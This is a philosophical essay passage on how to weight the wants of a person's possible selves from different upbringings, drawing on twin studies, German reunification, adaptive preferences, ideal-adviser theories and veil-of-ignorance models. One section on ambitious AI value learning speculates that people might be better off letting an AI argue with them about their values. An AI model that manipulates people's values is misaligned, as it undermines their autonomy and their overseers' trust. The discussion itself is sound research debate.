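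Some of what twin studies attribute to genes may work through upbringing too. Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026), in *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, point out that heritability estimates can include the effects of parents' genes on the home they provide. Twins can also influence each other. Using records of 44,500 pairs of American twins, Card and colleagues estimated that genes accounted for 21% of the variation in how much extra people earn because of the firm they work for. But 11.4% of same-sex twin pairs worked for the same firm, about twice the rate for other same-sex siblings. When they left out pairs who worked for the same firm, the estimate fell to 7%, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. Twins' influence on each other could also inflate heritability estimates for attitudes if identical twins talk to each other about politics more than fraternal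 twins do. It might have raised the average heritability of 31% in the 35 earlier studies of social values that they cite.

Finally, a share of variation depends on how much the surroundings vary among the people in the study. If growing up under a certain political regime moves an attitude by one standard deviation, and half the people in a study grew up under it, the regime accounts for 20% of the variation. If only one in a hundred did, it accounts for 1%, although it affected that person just as strongly. A study of twins who all grew up in West Germany would find no effect of communism.

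### What happens when the surroundings change

We can learn more about such effects when something outside a family changes its children's surroundings. In *The Formation of Prosociality*, Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2018) ran a randomised trial with 590 families in Bonn and Cologne who had low incomes, little education or only one parent at home. They chose 212 at random and offered each a mentor for a child of primary school age. The mentors, mostly university students, typically spent an afternoon a week with the child, cooking, visiting a zoo or just talking. Each pair spent an average of about 92 hours together.

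The researchers measured how readily the children shared with strangers, how much they trusted people and how considerate their mothers thought they were. Children offered a mentor scored 27.3% of a standard deviation higher on the three measures together than those not offered one. That closed the gap with children from better-off families, and the effect was still there two years after the programme ended. A quarter of the children offered a mentor never got one, so the effect on those who did is probably larger. But the mothers' ratings alone showed no significant difference, and all these families had volunteered.

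The effect is impressive for 92 hours, but we can infer little from it about any one child. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a random child from the mentoring group outscores a random child from the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if mentoring had no effect. If a student had taken the young Mara to the zoo every week, she might now be a little keener to give her money away, but it would be rash to put her in the row of the aid workers' Mara.

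A change of political system is a much bigger intervention. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005) treat the division of Germany as a natural experiment. After reunification, people from the East wanted more redistribution and state intervention than people from the West, even after allowing for differences in what they stood to gain. The effect was strongest among older people, who had lived longest under communism. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the difference would take one to two generations to disappear.

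That may have been optimistic. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023), in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, still found a difference 27 years after reunification, and the two sides were converging more slowly than before. Even young East Germans wanted a stronger state, and Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln trace this preference to the influence of parents. Germany wasn't a perfect experiment, since many people who disliked the communist system left the East before the Berlin Wall went up. The comparison also can't separate the effects of childhood from those of adult experience, because older East Germans had spent much of their working lives under communism as well.

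China provides a cleaner test of schooling alone. Between 2004 and 2010 the government introduced new politics textbooks in different provinces at different times, partly to change what students thought. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University. They compared students just young enough to get the new books with slightly older ones from the same province, and used the provinces that hadn't yet switched to account for changes that affected everyone. The new books had often moved attitudes in the direction the government intended, including towards more positive views of how China is governed. Evidence that the students also behaved differently was mixed. These were students at one of the country's best universities, and the books may have affected other people more or less.

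This research makes it plausible that different upbringings would have changed some of what Mara wants, but none of these studies could fill in her table. Small changes in upbringing seem to have small average effects, so the selves from childhoods close to her own may often agree, in which case their exact weights matter little.

### Does being likely make an upbringing count for more?

The textbook reform also shows the most worrying problem with realistic weights, which is that a government that controls the schools can change what a person "really" wants just by making one kind of childhood more common. Suppose that before Mara's birth, a new government closes the universities in her country and sends most academics to work on farms. If we hold fixed only her country, the weights change from 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05 to, say, 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. Each possible Mara would still want what she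 would have wanted before, but the aggregate preference changes from studying abroad to buying the farm.

Poverty could do the same. If most children in a country leave school at twelve to support their families, the selves who never had the chance to want a degree get most of the weight. It's hard to see why those selves should have more authority over what is good for her just because their childhood was common.

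There is some reason to weight by likelihood, though. The usual reason for averaging is that Mara's upbringing was an accident, and likelihood measures how accidental her wish for the farm was. If she would have wanted it after nearly every childhood she could easily have had, the wish wasn't a fluke, even if some very unlikely childhood would have changed her mind. But a wish can be very common because propaganda is everywhere, so likelihood doesn't show whether the influences behind the wish were good.

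Defenders of realistic weights can reply that any departure from likelihood needs a value judgement. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, mentions indoctrination, such as teaching the virtues of communism in schools, as a possible cause of the difference between East and West Germans. West German schools also taught children values. Anyone who wants to give East German childhoods less weight than their probability has to explain why one was indoctrination and the other was education, and people who grew up on different sides of the border may not accept the same explanation. Realistic weights don't require them to agree about this. Once they agree on which facts to hold fixed, they can try to settle the rest with evidence.

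That is an advantage, but agreeing on which facts to hold fixed can require the same judgement. For example, a girl might have been born in Leipzig in January 1944. The Allies signed their agreement on the occupation zones that September. American troops captured Leipzig in April 1945 but handed it over to the Soviet Union in July. If history can vary only from the girl's first birthday, she was almost certain to have a communist schooling, whereas if it can vary from her birth, before the Allies had signed the agreement, she had some chance of growing up in a western zone. Someone who thinks East German schools corrupted their pupils' wants can therefore start from her birth, while someone who admires those schools can start from her first birthday. Both can call their weights realistic.

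## Can the weights favour good upbringings?

*Idealised weights* favour upbringings that are good by some standard. One possible Mara might have had a father who beat her until she stopped asking for anything, and another might have grown up in a sect that trained her to want whatever its leader wanted. Few people would let either count as much as the other Maras. Equal weights would count both in full, and realistic weights would give them a large say in any country where such childhoods were common.

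A simple way to build them is to give each upbringing a score from 0 to 1, multiply its likelihood by its score, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. If $p(h)$ is the likelihood and $q(h)$ the score, then

$$w(h) = \frac{p(h)\,q(h)}{\sum_k p(k)\,q(k)}.$$

Suppose we hold Mara's parents fixed, so that the likelihoods are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and give the city and the aid workers full marks. Mara then buys the farm if the village scores above about 0.44, gives the money away if it scores between 0.06 and 0.44, and studies abroad if it scores below 0.06. Two people could agree that the village was a rather poor place to grow up, but get different answers because one scored it 0.4 and the other 0.5.

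### Growing up with too few options

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster took this as his model of an *adaptive preference*. In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, Colburn (2011) describes this as a preference that a person has unconsciously altered in light of the options available. Elster thinks adaptive preferences are bad because they undermine our autonomy. Colburn agrees, but finds Elster's explanation of why they do so inadequate. He thinks they undermine autonomy because adaptation works through causes that the person is necessarily unaware of, so she hasn't decided on the preference for herself.

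The village Mara's utility of 0 for studying abroad could be a case of sour grapes. If nobody from her village had ever gone to university, she may have decided early on that she wouldn't like it. But the city Mara's 0 for the farm could have the same explanation, since few children in a city flat can expect to own land. Every childhood puts some things out of reach, so excluding every self with adaptive wants would leave nobody to average. Weights are also too coarse for this problem, because they apply to a whole self when only one of her wants may be adaptive.

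In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes much more serious cases from India. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage and thought of abuse as painful but part of a woman's lot. Jayamma did heavier work than the men at a brick kiln for less pay, and it didn't strike her as wrong. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked with women who had too little to eat and no reliable clean water but had not considered themselves malnourished. After a government awareness programme, they protected their food from flies, washed more often and demanded clean water and electricity from the local government. They were happy with the improvements and wouldn't have chosen to go back.

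Some of the changes in Andhra Pradesh were in the women's beliefs about their health. Mara's table leaves out false beliefs, so correcting the beliefs of a self like theirs might already change what she wants, in which case we wouldn't need to reduce her weight. Jayamma is a harder case. She knew what the men earned but, according to Nussbaum, she lacked a sense that she had rights that someone could violate. It's not obvious that more facts about the brick kiln would have given her that sense.

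Nussbaum asks what should guide a country's basic political principles, not what one woman would have wanted. She rejects the view that all existing preferences should count equally, because it implies that Jayamma's pay should stay as it is. She also rejects the opposite view, which she calls platonism, that people's desires are irrelevant to what is good for them. Her own approach starts from a list of things everyone should be able to do, such as live in good health and be safe from violence, and leaves people free to decide whether to do them.

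A list like this suits idealised weights quite well. We can use it to count hunger, beatings and a lack of schooling against a childhood without implying anything about whether an adult should buy a farm. Someone who instead scored upbringings by whether they produced generous adults would have decided that Mara should give her money away before doing any averaging.

But even a modest list contains value judgements. Nussbaum argues that any procedure we could accept for deriving political principles from people's desires would contain so many values that it would become a view about what is good. If the same is true here, averaging with idealised weights amounts to applying an ethical view about childhood.

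Theories also differ on what, if anything, is wrong with people who have adaptive preferences. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of public opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, divides these theories into two classes. According to the first, a woman who accepts abuse is irrational, lacks autonomy or isn't acting in line with her identity. According to the second, accepting it can be a sound response to her alternatives. If the second is right, a deprived Mara may be good at judging options, and we should ask what she would want if she had an inheritance before we conclude that her upbringing disqualifies her.

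### Wants of one's own

We could weight upbringings by how a child came to want things instead of by what she had. Stoljar (2024), in *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, explains that feminist writers, like other philosophers, usually understand autonomy as acting on motives, reasons or values that are one's own. Adaptive preferences are a hard case for this idea, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them alongside excessive deference to other people's wishes. It is hard to say what makes a value someone's own when other people gave her nearly all her values.

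In a well-known example from Alfred Mele, Ann and Beth are philosophers. Ann has chosen over many years to put her work first. Beth had wider interests until brainwashers secretly gave her Ann's values overnight. They now hold the same values equally firmly, but Mele thinks that only Ann holds them autonomously, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's ability to judge and revise her own values. So autonomy depends partly on a person's history, as any measure used to score upbringings must.

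This test is hard to apply to early childhood. A three-year-old can't yet judge and revise her values, so her parents can't bypass that ability, whether they take her to the fields or to the library. The test works better for later childhood. If the sect punishes its teenagers for asking questions and the village school encourages questions, we have a reason to score the sect lower, and that reason doesn't depend on what either group ends up wanting.

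John Christman's account gives the person herself a larger role. Roughly, a desire is hers if she wouldn't feel alienated from it after reflecting on how it came about. The village Mara could learn that she wants the farm because her grandfather took her on his tractor, and want it no less. But the Mara from the sect might also approve of her history, because the sect has taught her to be grateful for it. Christman therefore adds that the reflection must be free of manipulation and similar distortions. That seems right, but then the added condition, not Mara's own judgement, excludes the sect, and we have to say which influences distort reflection and which merely shape it.

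### Knowing more

A third standard favours selves with a lot of knowledge and experience. It comes from *ideal-adviser theories*, on which a person's good depends on what a better-informed version of herself would want for her. In Peter Railton's version, that adviser has full and vivid knowledge of the person and her circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink something clear instead.

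Lonnie's case is easy because he and his adviser both want him to feel better, whereas Mara's selves disagree about ends as well as means. If we gave a higher score to upbringings that teach children more, we would have to compare what a child learns about universities in an academic household with what a child learns about bad harvests on a farm.

We could instead give every adviser all the information, but David Sobel argues that one adviser may not be able to hold it all. Knowing a life includes knowing what it is like to live it, and some lives feel the way they do only to people who haven't known others. Someone who has lived in a modern city can't experience an Amish life as the Amish do, because she knows what she is missing. If she tries many lives in turn, each affects how she experiences the next. We might therefore end up with several well-informed advisers, each formed by different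 experiences, who disagree about which life is better.

Connie Rosati reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review. Choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of resolute obtuseness changes the tastes of the person who chooses, unlike choosing between two flavours of ice cream. To appreciate either life fully, she must already be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality left with which to prefer one. Rosati also doubts that a person must care what her adviser wants. A woman with little empathy may be unmoved by what a highly empathetic version of herself would want, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie merely because an imaginary chocolate lover would want her to.

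Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He suggests that an adviser might need to know only as much as the actual person can know. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers a related objection of Rosati's, that these theories identify a person with her current motives and so can't handle questions about what kind of person to be. He proposes counting a person's ideals for herself among her motives.

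Neither reply helps us weight Mara's upbringings. If an adviser needs to know only what the actual person could know, the limits on what she must know will depend on how she grew up. The village Mara and the city Mara will also have different ideals, so counting ideals among their motives preserves the disagreement. Sobel's and Rosati's objections give a reason to average, because they make it doubtful that a single adviser could replace all the Maras. But once each Mara is well informed in her own way, we can no longer use information to decide whose wants should count for more.

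### Who chooses the standard?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has some sympathy for the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of her would value, but he asks what makes one idealisation better than another. We can test how well someone judges the time by checking her answers against a clock. This view allows no such check for values, because the idealised person's answers are supposed to be what makes things valuable. Carlsmith considers whether we could choose the idealisation by the person's actual attitudes, by the attitudes she would have if she were idealised, or without referring to her attitudes at all.

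Full information is the best candidate for a standard that doesn't depend on her attitudes, because someone who knows all the facts has nothing left to learn. But Carlsmith points out that the facts don't settle how to balance competing wants, and the order in which she learns the facts may affect what she ends up wanting. A being that knew everything might also be so alien that its preferences would seem insane to her. If we add further requirements, such as empathy or a calm mood, we need a reason beyond the facts to prefer empathy to indifference.

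Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She could regard the book as brainwashing or as showing her a better way to live, and after reading it she would think the latter. Similarly, a childhood with aid workers might make Mara vividly aware of hunger, and it's hard to say from outside whether this would distort her wants or improve them.

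One test for brainwashing is whether the same method could have convinced Mara of anything at all. Carlsmith mentions this test, which came up in his discussions with Carl Shulman, but notes that ordinary love for a home town would fail it, because a child who grew up elsewhere would have loved another town. Mara's attachment to the farm would fail for the same reason. The test might also miss the novel, which may convert people only because of its content.

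If we use Mara's actual attitudes instead, she can choose the standard herself. But she may be undecided about that too, and it isn't clear why her views about upbringings should overrule her views about farms. Suppose she thinks the best childhoods include plenty of books, then learns that weighting upbringings this way favours studying abroad over buying the farm. She could reasonably treat that as a reason to change the weights, but a method that fixes her standard in advance doesn't allow it. The method also preserves any mistakes she makes in choosing the standard, including a decision to stop learning early.

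If an idealised Mara chose, we could correct such mistakes, but we need a standard before we can idealise her. Carlsmith compares this with defining the best voting procedure as the one people would choose using the best voting procedure. We could require only that the Mara a standard produces would choose that standard again. Carlsmith thinks this test is far too easy to pass, because someone who brainwashed him into wanting nothing but paperclips could also make him see the brainwashing as enlightenment.

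Adding more checks doesn't help much either. If ten copies of Carlsmith thought about a question for a thousand years, with other copies approving each step, he would still wonder why there weren't a hundred copies. He ends up treating his possible selves as advisers he can trust or ignore, which leaves the standard up to the person making the choice.

### Weights that approve of themselves

Self-approval might be more demanding if the selves had to agree on the weights together. Let each Mara say how much weight every upbringing should get, and write $A(h,k)$ for the weight that the self with upbringing $h$ gives to upbringing $k$. We then look for weights that stay the same when we use them to average these opinions:

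$$w(k) = \sum_h w(h)\,A(h,k).$$

Suppose first that every self approves only of her own upbringing. Then $A(h,k)$ is 1 when $h$ and $k$ are the same and 0 otherwise, so the equation reduces to $w(k) = w(k)$. Any weights satisfy this, which is the simplest form of Carlsmith's complaint.

Now leave the aid workers out, and suppose that the village Mara gives 0.9 to the village and 0.1 to the city, while the city Mara gives 0.4 to the village and 0.6 to the city. If $v$ is the village's weight, it must satisfy

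$$v = 0.9v + 0.4(1-v),$$

so $v = 0.8$, and the city gets 0.2. No other weights work. We can also get there step by step. If we start with equal weights, averaging the two opinions gives the village 0.65. Using these new weights to average the opinions again gives 0.725, then 0.7625, and each round halves the remaining distance to 0.8.

This looks like progress, because the selves' own opinions have produced definite weights without an outside standard. (The statistician Morris DeGroot used the same mathematics in 1974 for experts who repeatedly revise their estimates in light of one another's, where weights of this kind determine how much each original estimate counts in the consensus.) The stable weights also change what Mara does. With equal weights on these two upbringings, the farm scores 0.5 and giving the money away scores 0.6, but with the stable weights the farm scores 0.8 and wins.

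The village owes its 0.8 to the village Mara's self-assurance. In general, if the village Mara gives a share $a$ to the city and the city Mara gives a share $b$ to the village, the village ends up with

$$v = \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

The city Mara gives away four times as much weight as the village Mara, so she ends up with a quarter as much. She may have lost influence because the academics taught her that other people's ways of life deserve respect.

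This makes the method bad at excluding indoctrination. Suppose the Mara who grew up in the sect gives its upbringing 99%, and all the other Maras give it only 1%. If $s$ is its stable weight, then $s = 0.01(1-s) + 0.99s$, so $s = 0.5$. The sect's upbringing gets half the total weight even though every other Mara gives it almost none. If the Mara from the sect gave it 100%, it would get all the weight.

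An abusive upbringing, by contrast, can get little weight. A Mara whose father beat her may not think the beatings qualified her to decide anything. If she gives her own upbringing 5% and all the others give it 1%, its stable weight is about 1%. So the method can largely exclude harm that the victim recognises as harm, but it does much worse with harm that teaches her to approve of it.

We could stop selves from voting for their own upbringing, but the answer would then depend on how finely we divide the upbringings. With only a village and a city, each Mara would have to give all her weight to the other upbringing, so the village and the city would get 0.5 each. If we divide the village into a hill village and a valley village, whose Maras give each other 0.9 and the city 0.1, the two villages together get 10/11, or about 0.91, because their Maras can vote for each other. The original method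 doesn't have this fault, as long as each self gives the two villages together what she gave the undivided one.

Since the stable weights are averages of the selves' opinions, they do keep each upbringing's share between the smallest and the largest that any self gives it. If all the Maras, including the one who was beaten, agreed that beatings should count for at most 5%, the stable weights would stay within that limit, even if the Maras disagreed about the farm. How much this helps depends on whether people with very different childhoods would agree about what makes a childhood bad, and members of a sect are the least likely to agree.

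### Starting from the present person

A discussion among AI researchers suggests another way to stop the circle. *What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah 2018) considers having an AI infer a utility function from human behaviour and then maximise it. *Ambitious Value Learning* (Garriga Alonso 2019) calls this the "traditional" research agenda of AI safety. To see whether it could work even in principle, Shah assumes unlimited computing power and data. The AI could place someone in any simulated environment, with false memories of her life so far, and watch what she does. With such an AI, we could fill in Mara's table by experiment.

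Wei Dai objected in the comments that people with different life experiences end up with different values, so these experiments wouldn't reveal one complete and consistent utility function. More broadly, machine-learning systems often go wrong in situations unlike those they learned from, and in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be immune.

Shah suggested that the simulations start from the present person, keeping all her real memories and adding false ones only from today onwards. Her life up to now would then count as part of who she is. But he also thought that if different experiences make someone a different person with different values, that is a good reason to expect the whole project of finding her true utility function to fail.

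Dai was less pessimistic and proposed two stages. The AI would first learn only how the present person wants her life to go while she works out what she values. She might want a safe and supportive place to think and talk with others, with some help and safeguards from the AI. The AI would then use these preferences to compute a distribution of "preferred" future lives, and learn her full utility function from those lives alone. The distribution is a set of idealised weights determined by the present person's preferences, but it covers future lives instead of childhoods.

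Shah replied that this assumes people can be wrong about everything except how they want their lives to go. He thought this assumption was better than most but could still be false. For example, people say they want to be free from manipulation, but they might be better off letting an AI argue with them about their values. Dai conceded that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his life to go. He said he wanted freedom from manipulation only because he didn't know how to let an AI change his mind safely. Shah agreed that the result wouldn't be exactly right but thought it might be close enough to lead to a great future.

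Lukas Gloor, who joined the discussion later, found it trivially true that he would have had different values after a different life, and perhaps even if he had read Yudkowsky before the philosopher Peter Singer. He thought starting from the present person dealt with this, and asked whether the real concern was that a person's values could still develop in different ways from now on. Shah confirmed that it was, and added that some people might also find the present person an arbitrary place to start. Someone who hears one convincing moral argument but never hears another may end up with different goals than if they had heard only the second. Gloor accepted this but hoped that, without harmful outside pressure, the order of the arguments would rarely make something he cares about a great deal lose all its importance.

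Starting from the present person means using the actual Mara's opinion about the weights instead of looking for weights that all the selves' opinions support. Mara grew up in the village and gives it a weight of 0.9, so the farm scores 0.9 and she buys it. If she had grown up in the city, she would have given 0.4 to the village and 0.6 to the city, and the farm would have come last. The calculation is no longer circular, but her upbringing now determines the weights that were supposed to correct for it.

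This is less of a problem than letting her upbringing directly determine the choice of the farm. People can be better at choosing whom to trust than at answering the question themselves, as when they choose a doctor. A woman who has never thought seriously about money may still know that she thinks badly when she is tired or frightened, and she can ask for a future in which she is neither. Most people would probably ask for much the same, whatever their childhood.

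However, Dai chose the safety and support in Dai's example. A woman who thought as Vasanti once did might want a future in which her husband made the important decisions, and the Mara from the sect might want to do all her reflecting under its leader's guidance. If the AI respects those wishes, the indoctrination will also shape the preferred lives. If it overrides them, its designers need a standard for good conditions that doesn't depend on the present person's approval, so they again have to defend something like Nussbaum's list.

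## How do veil-of-ignorance theories handle the same choice?

Mara's opinion about the weights depends on where she grew up, so we could try asking someone who doesn't know which Mara she is. Philosophers and economists use a similar idea, the *veil of ignorance*, to work out what is fair. Someone behind the veil chooses policies or principles for a society without knowing which of its members she will be, so she can't favour herself. She still has to decide how much weight to give to the possibility of being each member, and theorists have disagreed about this for decades.

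### An equal chance of being anyone

In the 1950s the economist Harsanyi imagined an *impartial observer* who has an equal chance of being each member of society. She would take on the tastes and circumstances of whoever she became. When she considers being a fisherman, she has to value a boat as he does, even if she dislikes boats now.

Harsanyi proved that this observer ranks policies by a kind of average utility. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain the proof's assumptions in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. First, the observer is rational about risk. For example, her preferences aren't circular, and adding the same chance of a third prospect to two others doesn't change which of the two she prefers. Second, if she knows who she will be, she ranks everything as that person does. Third, one policy is morally better than another exactly when she would prefer it if she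 had an equal chance of being anyone.

Let $v_i(x)$ be the utility that the observer gives to being person $i$ when society chooses $x$. With $n$ people, her expected utility is the sum of the $v_i(x)$ divided by $n$. Since she ranks gambles as person $i$ does when she is sure to be that person, $v_i$ can differ from person $i$'s own utility function only in its units and its zero point, so $v_i = a_i u_i + b_i$ with $a_i$ positive. Therefore

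$$V(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i\,u_i(x) + \text{a constant}.$$

If the three Maras were a society and all the $a_i$ were equal, the observer would give the money away, because that option has the highest average, 0.73. But the $a_i$ work like the choice of units, so an equal chance of being each Mara doesn't give them equal influence until someone has compared how much is at stake for each.

The mathematics doesn't favour equal chances over unequal ones either. An observer with an 80% chance of being the village Mara could be just as rational and faithful to each Mara's tastes, and she would give the village a weight of 0.8. Harsanyi used equal chances because he thought impartiality between people requires them.

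Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities needn't measure well-being, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that utilitarianism needs a further argument on this point. For example, the village Mara's 0.6 for giving the money away only reflects how she compares giving with a gamble. Giving might be 60% of the way from her worst option to her best, or it might be much less good and she rates it that high because she hates gambling.

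### Rawls hides the tastes

John Rawls popularized the veil of ignorance in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but he didn't want people behind it to use probabilities. Gajdos and Kandil (2006), in *The Ignorant Observer*, quote him as saying that probabilities "must have an objective basis" if they are to justify a rational decision. Harsanyi agreed that people should use the best information they have, but when they have none, he made the chances equal, which Rawls thought nothing justified. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call Rawls's grounds spurious because they don't think that using probabilities behind the veil depends on the principle of indifference. The thought experiment could simply stipulate equal chances.

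Rawls argued that people behind the veil would follow the *maximin* rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is best. He thought this rule made sense only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about getting more than the rule guarantees, and face some alternatives with outcomes they could hardly accept.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 with the example of a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job in the city and a much better one in Chicago, which she would have to fly to. Under maximin, she should take the bad job because the plane might crash, however unlikely that is. Harsanyi also argued that anyone who follows maximin behind the veil acts as if she were almost certain to be the worst-off person in society. The flight is a poor counterexample to Rawls's view, since it doesn't meet his conditions for using maximin, but the second argument is harder to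 answer. If people behind the veil have no basis for any probabilities, they can't justify acting as if the worst were nearly certain.

For Mara's problem, how Harsanyi and Rawls treat tastes matters more than the argument about maximin. Harsanyi's observer takes on each person's tastes and averages the results, while Rawls's veil hides all tastes, including those an upbringing shapes. People behind the veil don't know their class, their talents or what they believe makes a life good, so they can't ask how much they would enjoy owning a farm. They compare societies by *primary goods*, such as rights, opportunities, income and the social conditions for self-respect, which Rawls expects people to want whatever else they want.

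If we did the same for Mara, we wouldn't need weights for her three selves, but we would also lose most of our reasons for choosing between her options. Giving the money away comes last if we judge by income and wealth, because she could sell a farm or earn more with a degree. Yet giving does best when we average what the three Maras want with equal weights. Rawls didn't intend his theory for such cases. His principles apply to a society's basic institutions, so we might use them to decide whether every village should have a good school, but not what one woman should do with an inheritance.

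Hiding tastes isn't perfectly neutral, either. Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that primary goods don't serve all conceptions of a good life equally well. Extra income is more useful to a Mara who wants to travel than to one who wants her neighbours to keep farming together.

### The ignorant observer

Economists often read Rawls as applying maximin to utilities, tastes included, which makes his view easier to compare with Harsanyi's. Gajdos and Kandil (2008) put both views into one model in *The ignorant observer*. Their observer doesn't know the probability of being each person and can't rule out any set of probabilities. She might be equally likely to be anyone, or certain to be one particular person.

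A very cautious observer would judge each option by the least favourable of these probabilities. Since she can't rule out being the person who gets least from the option, its score is that person's utility, and she follows maximin. Harsanyi's observer ignores all the probabilities except the equal ones at the centre of the set. Gajdos and Kandil also allow observers in between, who shrink the set towards its centre before looking for the least favourable probabilities. Under their strongest conditions, the score of an option is

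$$V(x) = \theta \min_i u_i(x) + (1-\theta)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i(x),$$

where $\theta$ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the observer's caution. Harsanyi's rule has $\theta = 0$ and maximin has $\theta = 1$. Both treat people impartially, so Gajdos and Kandil conclude that impartiality can't settle the dispute between them.

For the three Maras, it doesn't matter how cautious the observer is.

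| Option | Lowest utility | Equal-weight average | Score with θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the farm (F) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Give the money away (D) | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Study abroad (T) | 0 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

Giving the money away has both the highest average and the highest minimum, so it wins whatever $\theta$ is. On the list with eight kinds of village, buying the farm has the highest average, 0.80, compared with 0.64 for giving the money away. The minimums stay the same, because listing the village Mara eight times doesn't change what any Mara wants, so giving still wins if $\theta$ is more than about 0.21. Caution makes the answer less sensitive to how finely we divide the upbringings.

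However, caution also makes it more sensitive to which upbringings we include. Suppose we add a Mara whose parents lost their savings to a fraudulent charity, and who gives the farm 1, studying abroad 0.5 and giving the money away 0. Every option now has a minimum of 0, so a strict follower of maximin can't choose between them, even if this childhood was one in a million.

With four Maras, tossing a coin can also score highest under the formula. A fair toss between buying the farm and giving the money away has a slightly lower average than giving (0.525 against 0.55), but its minimum is 0.3 instead of 0. It therefore scores higher than all three options if $\theta$ is more than about 0.08. No fixed weights could produce this result, because a toss's weighted average always lies between those of its two outcomes.

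All these comparisons assume that 0 and 1 mean the same thing for every Mara. Gajdos and Kandil get this from the condition that the range of possible well-being is the same whoever the observer turns out to be, which leads to the zero-one rule that Pettigrew rejects. Gajdos and Kandil consider the objection that a disabled person may be unable to reach the same level of well-being as someone who isn't disabled, and reply that we can include an outcome in which she isn't disabled. That reply doesn't help much with a Mara whose father beat her until she stopped asking for anything, because we have to compare the selves' utilities for the options the actual Mara faces, and none of those options would change her childhood.

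Gajdos and Kandil favour a mixture, with $\theta$ strictly between 0 and 1. They find maximin too cautious, because it requires the observer to think that being the worst-off person for certain is at least as good as not knowing who she will be. They find Harsanyi's rule not sensitive enough to inequality. If one policy gives two people utilities of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1, his rule ranks both equal to a policy that gives each person 0.5. A mixture ranks the equal policy higher, but only when equality helps the worst-off. If a third person gets 0 in every case, the mixture also ranks all three policies equally, as Gajdos and Kandil admit. They suspect that Rawls might have accepted a mixture, since he once wrote of maximin that he did "not wish to overemphasize this criterion".

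### Accidents of birth and life chances

In the 1960s, the economist Peter Diamond criticised Harsanyi over equality. *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* (Grant, Kajii and colleagues, 2009) develops his criticism with an example in which two people want something that can't be divided. Suppose it is a farm, and we could either give it to the first person or toss a coin for it. An observer with an equal chance of being either person has a 50% chance of getting the farm either way, so Harsanyi's rule ranks the two options equally. Diamond thought that a fair-minded person might prefer the coin toss because it gives both people a chance. Harsanyi replied that "the great lottery of (pre-)life" had already given them both a chance.

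Grant and colleagues trace the disagreement to two kinds of luck. *Accidents of birth* are the imaginary risks that the observer faces about who she will be. *Life chances* are the real risks that people face once they exist. Harsanyi's assumptions require the observer to treat the two alike. Without that requirement, the score of a policy becomes

$$V(x) = \sum_i z_i\,\phi_i\big(U_i(x)\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the chance of being person $i$, $U_i(x)$ is that person's expected utility, and $\phi_i$ is an increasing function that converts it into the observer's own scale. If every $\phi_i$ is a straight line, we get Harsanyi's rule back. Provided people disagree enough about the options, the observer prefers life chances to accidents of birth exactly when every $\phi_i$ is concave, which means that it rises less and less steeply.

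Suppose $\phi$ is the square root for both people. Giving the farm to one of them outright scores $0.5(1) + 0.5(0) = 0.5$. Tossing a coin gives each an expected utility of 0.5 and scores $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, so this observer tosses the coin.

The functions can also differ from person to person, because people differ in how they feel about risk. Grant and colleagues imagine that one person likes a 50% chance of the whole good as much as half of it for certain, while another likes the same gamble only as much as a third of it for certain. If the observer would be equally happy to be either person with any given share, she should prefer to face the gamble as the first. Harsanyi's rule can't represent that preference. Treating the two kinds of luck differently doesn't always favour equality, either. If everyone except the observer hated risk, she might prefer a society that settled people's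 fates before they were born, to spare them the worry.

For Mara, a change in $\phi$ can alter the decision even when no option involves a gamble. With the realistic weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 as the chances of being each Mara, and the cube root as $\phi$, the farm still scores 0.80, because the cube roots of 0 and 1 are 0 and 1. The score for giving the money away rises from 0.62 to 0.85, so Mara gives it away. But she needs a reason to use such a curve, and fairness doesn't provide one. Tossing a coin between the farm and a place at university would be fair to two sisters, but it would give the city Mara no chance of studying abroad, because she doesn't exist.

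### Beliefs behind the veil

The observers so far are uncertain about who they will be, but they may also be uncertain about how a policy will turn out. In *The Impartial Observer under Uncertainty*, Berens and Chochua have the observer take on each person's beliefs as well as their tastes. Their example is a team of American soldiers in Afghanistan in 2005 deciding whether to kill or release some goatherds who had discovered them. The soldiers might agree about which outcomes were best and still disagree about how likely the goatherds were to inform the Taliban. Berens and Chochua think that someone can't truly accept another person's view without accepting that person's beliefs about such likelihoods.

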